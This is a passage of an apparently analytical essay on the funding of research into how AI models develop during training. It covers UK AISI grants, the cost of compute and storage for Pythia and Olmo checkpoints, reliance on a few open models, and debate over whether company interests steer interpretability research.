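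Many of the institute's questions concern the same problems that researchers have met in small networks:

- Which few quantities, perhaps including the local learning coefficient, are enough to describe the state of a training run?
- Why do runs with the same architecture end up with different solutions, and which training conditions select each one?
- Are there critical periods, after which a network can no longer learn an ability properly?
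- What is the least that developers must record during training to find out later whether a model had formed goals of its own?

UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrates. The fund began in 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, so AI companies help pay for the fund that made the most detailed request for research on training.

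More than 800 teams applied for grants from UK AISI, which shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include learning theory. Its criteria included innovation, feasibility and "actionability". The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. In February the government promised a second round that summer, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

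In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) also support interpretability. Both helped fund the study by Haklay and colleagues on agents that interpret circuits, DARPA through its AIQ programme and the NSF through a student's fellowship. The acknowledgements also list funding from the US Army's research laboratory, the European Research Council, two Israeli public bodies, Coefficient Giving, a laboratory that MIT runs with IBM, and the carmaker Hyundai. With nine funders, it is hard to say whose priorities the study reflects.

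### What it costs to study training

Anyone can download a finished open model, but studying training also requires saved checkpoints, a record of the training data and repeated runs. We can estimate the cost of the runs with a common rule of thumb, that training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations for a model with N weights and D tokens of text. For Pythia's largest model, this is 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. Suppose that a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then the costs are roughly as follows:

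| Training runs | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| One run of a 12-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens | 15,000 | $30,000 |
| Ten runs of that model | 150,000 | $300,000 |
| One run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, as for Olmo 3 | 175,000 | $350,000 |
| Ten runs of that model | 1,750,000 | $3.5 million |

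These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and data preparation, and they would change with the price and speed of the chips. But the ratios between the rows depend only on the sizes of the models and datasets. A university group could afford to train a small Pythia model with ten seeds. Doing the same with a model trained like Olmo 3 would cost more than the largest UK AISI grant. It would also cost more than the 2025 budget, about $2.5 million, of Timaeus (2025), a research group that specialises in applying singular learning theory to training.

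Storage is cheaper, but it limits how closely researchers can follow a run. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, and all 154 take up 3.7 terabytes. Saving the model after each of its 143,000 updates would take 3.4 petabytes. Researchers who want to start a new run from a checkpoint also need the optimiser's running averages, which can make each checkpoint several times larger.

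Analysis also costs money. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples over a handful of chains are often enough for a consistent estimate of the LLC, even in large models. But running four chains of 300 steps at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints could cost more than the training run itself, because it takes about 185,000 steps, each using about as much compute as a training step. Smaller batches or fewer checkpoints would reduce the cost.

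Amodei encourages academics to work on interpretability partly because much of it does not need huge computing resources. This is also true of much research on training, where experiments on grokking, simplicity bias and induction heads often use networks that are cheap to train hundreds of times. Cost is mainly an obstacle to testing whether the results hold in capable models.

### Relying on a few open models

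Few groups can pay for such training runs, so many depend on two organisations, EleutherAI for Pythia and Ai2 for the Olmo models and Olmicro. Coefficient Giving, a funder, has also used Pythia as a benchmark. Its 2025 guidance asked anyone designing a more transparent architecture to eventually build a language model at least as capable as the smallest original Pythia model.

This dependence affects which questions researchers can ask. EleutherAI trained Pythia on mostly English text, for example, so outsiders cannot use it to compare how models learn different languages. If either organisation lost the money to train new models or stopped publishing checkpoints, that would probably affect more research on training than the end of any single grant would.

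AI companies train the most capable models anyway and can save as many checkpoints as they like, so studying how those models develop costs them much less than it would cost an outsider. Outsiders can't do this research at all unless the companies share their checkpoints. Public knowledge of how the most capable models develop therefore depends largely on what these companies choose to study and publish.

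### Do companies and safety fears push the field away from training?

Biderman and colleagues write that the needs of companies and "anxieties about advanced AI" push mainstream mechanistic interpretability towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output, much as a company might have to do to comply with a regulation. They cite no evidence for this claim.

The claim about companies has some support. Amodei's documented interest in industries that pay for explanations is a commercial motive of this kind, as is Goodfire's aim of tracing how a model reached a given answer in medicine or finance. But these documents show only what the companies want. Showing that companies changed the field would require evidence that researchers would otherwise have studied something else. Company researchers have also done important work on training, including the study of induction heads by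 Olsson and colleagues, who were mostly at Anthropic.

The claim by Biderman and colleagues that fears of advanced AI are one cause of the focus on finished models is harder to defend, because those fears also motivate research on training. UK AISI wants to understand training because it worries about scheming models, and Timaeus studies training as a way to make advanced AI safe. Naomi Saphra, a co-author of their paper, had a grant from Coefficient Giving for technical AI safety research, so AI safety funding helped to pay for the paper itself. Fears of advanced AI may still favour research on finished models overall, but they clearly do not in every case.

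Funding does not seem to have pulled Timaeus towards applications. Its budget grew from $145,000 at its founding in 2023 to $2.5 million while it was mostly doing basic research, so its funders had evidently not insisted on applications first. In 2025 it planned to use singular learning theory on near-term problems, partly with UK AISI. One project was about whether a model's good test scores come from memorisation, and another was about how far someone could compress a model's weights, which matters if a thief wants to copy them. Timaeus says it had to test the theory and make its methods work on larger models before it could apply them. It also expects work on practical problems to improve the methods and make the group more credible.

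Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with much of the field's progress, but warn that companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may reveal little about how they work. Selective publication makes it harder to test whether company funding affects the direction of research. If a company studied training closely but published only its results on finished models, outsiders could not tell it from one that ignored training.

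The most concrete example from Sharkey and colleagues concerns how people use research results, not which topics researchers choose. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by telling a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false. Their review had authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, so working for a company does not always keep researchers from criticising company influence.

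Other researchers doubt that commercial motives are needed to explain why interpretability is popular. It has produced few clear improvements in what models can do, so it would be an odd choice for a company that only wants better products. It offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and it suits people trained in machine learning. The same reasons could explain why researchers prefer to study finished models, since an ablation on one model may take an afternoon, while a study of training needs many checkpoints and preferably several seeds. But research that doesn't directly improve a company's products can still help it commercially, for example by attracting talented staff or reassuring regulators.

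### How to tell whether money changes the balance

Published calls for proposals are good evidence of funders' priorities but weak evidence of how funders affect research. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected to fund some projects outside the 21 areas it listed, and researchers often describe work they already want to do in a funder's terms. A first step would be to list the projects each funder supported, record how much each received, and classify them by whether they studied finished models, training or applications. Papers' acknowledgements are not enough for this, because they rarely state how much each funder gave or which part of the work it paid for.

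One could measure how grants affect research direction by comparing similar researchers who did and did not receive them. UK AISI has the records to do this, since it turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. If funded applicants in learning theory later published more on training than unfunded ones with similar review scores, the grants probably made a difference. But the sample is small, so several funders would have to pool their records. If half of the 60 funded teams and 30% of the 41 others went on to study training, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The margin would be wider for learning theory alone, since only some of these teams work on it.

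The recent release of Olmicro offers another test of whether cost limits research on training, because it makes that research cheaper without changing what funders ask for. If many groups that had only studied finished models begin to use its checkpoints, cost was probably holding them back. If most of the users had already worked on Pythia, training studies are probably scarce for other reasons, such as researchers' interests or what their employers want. Someone would have to check what the users had published before, because download counts alone could not distinguish these cases.
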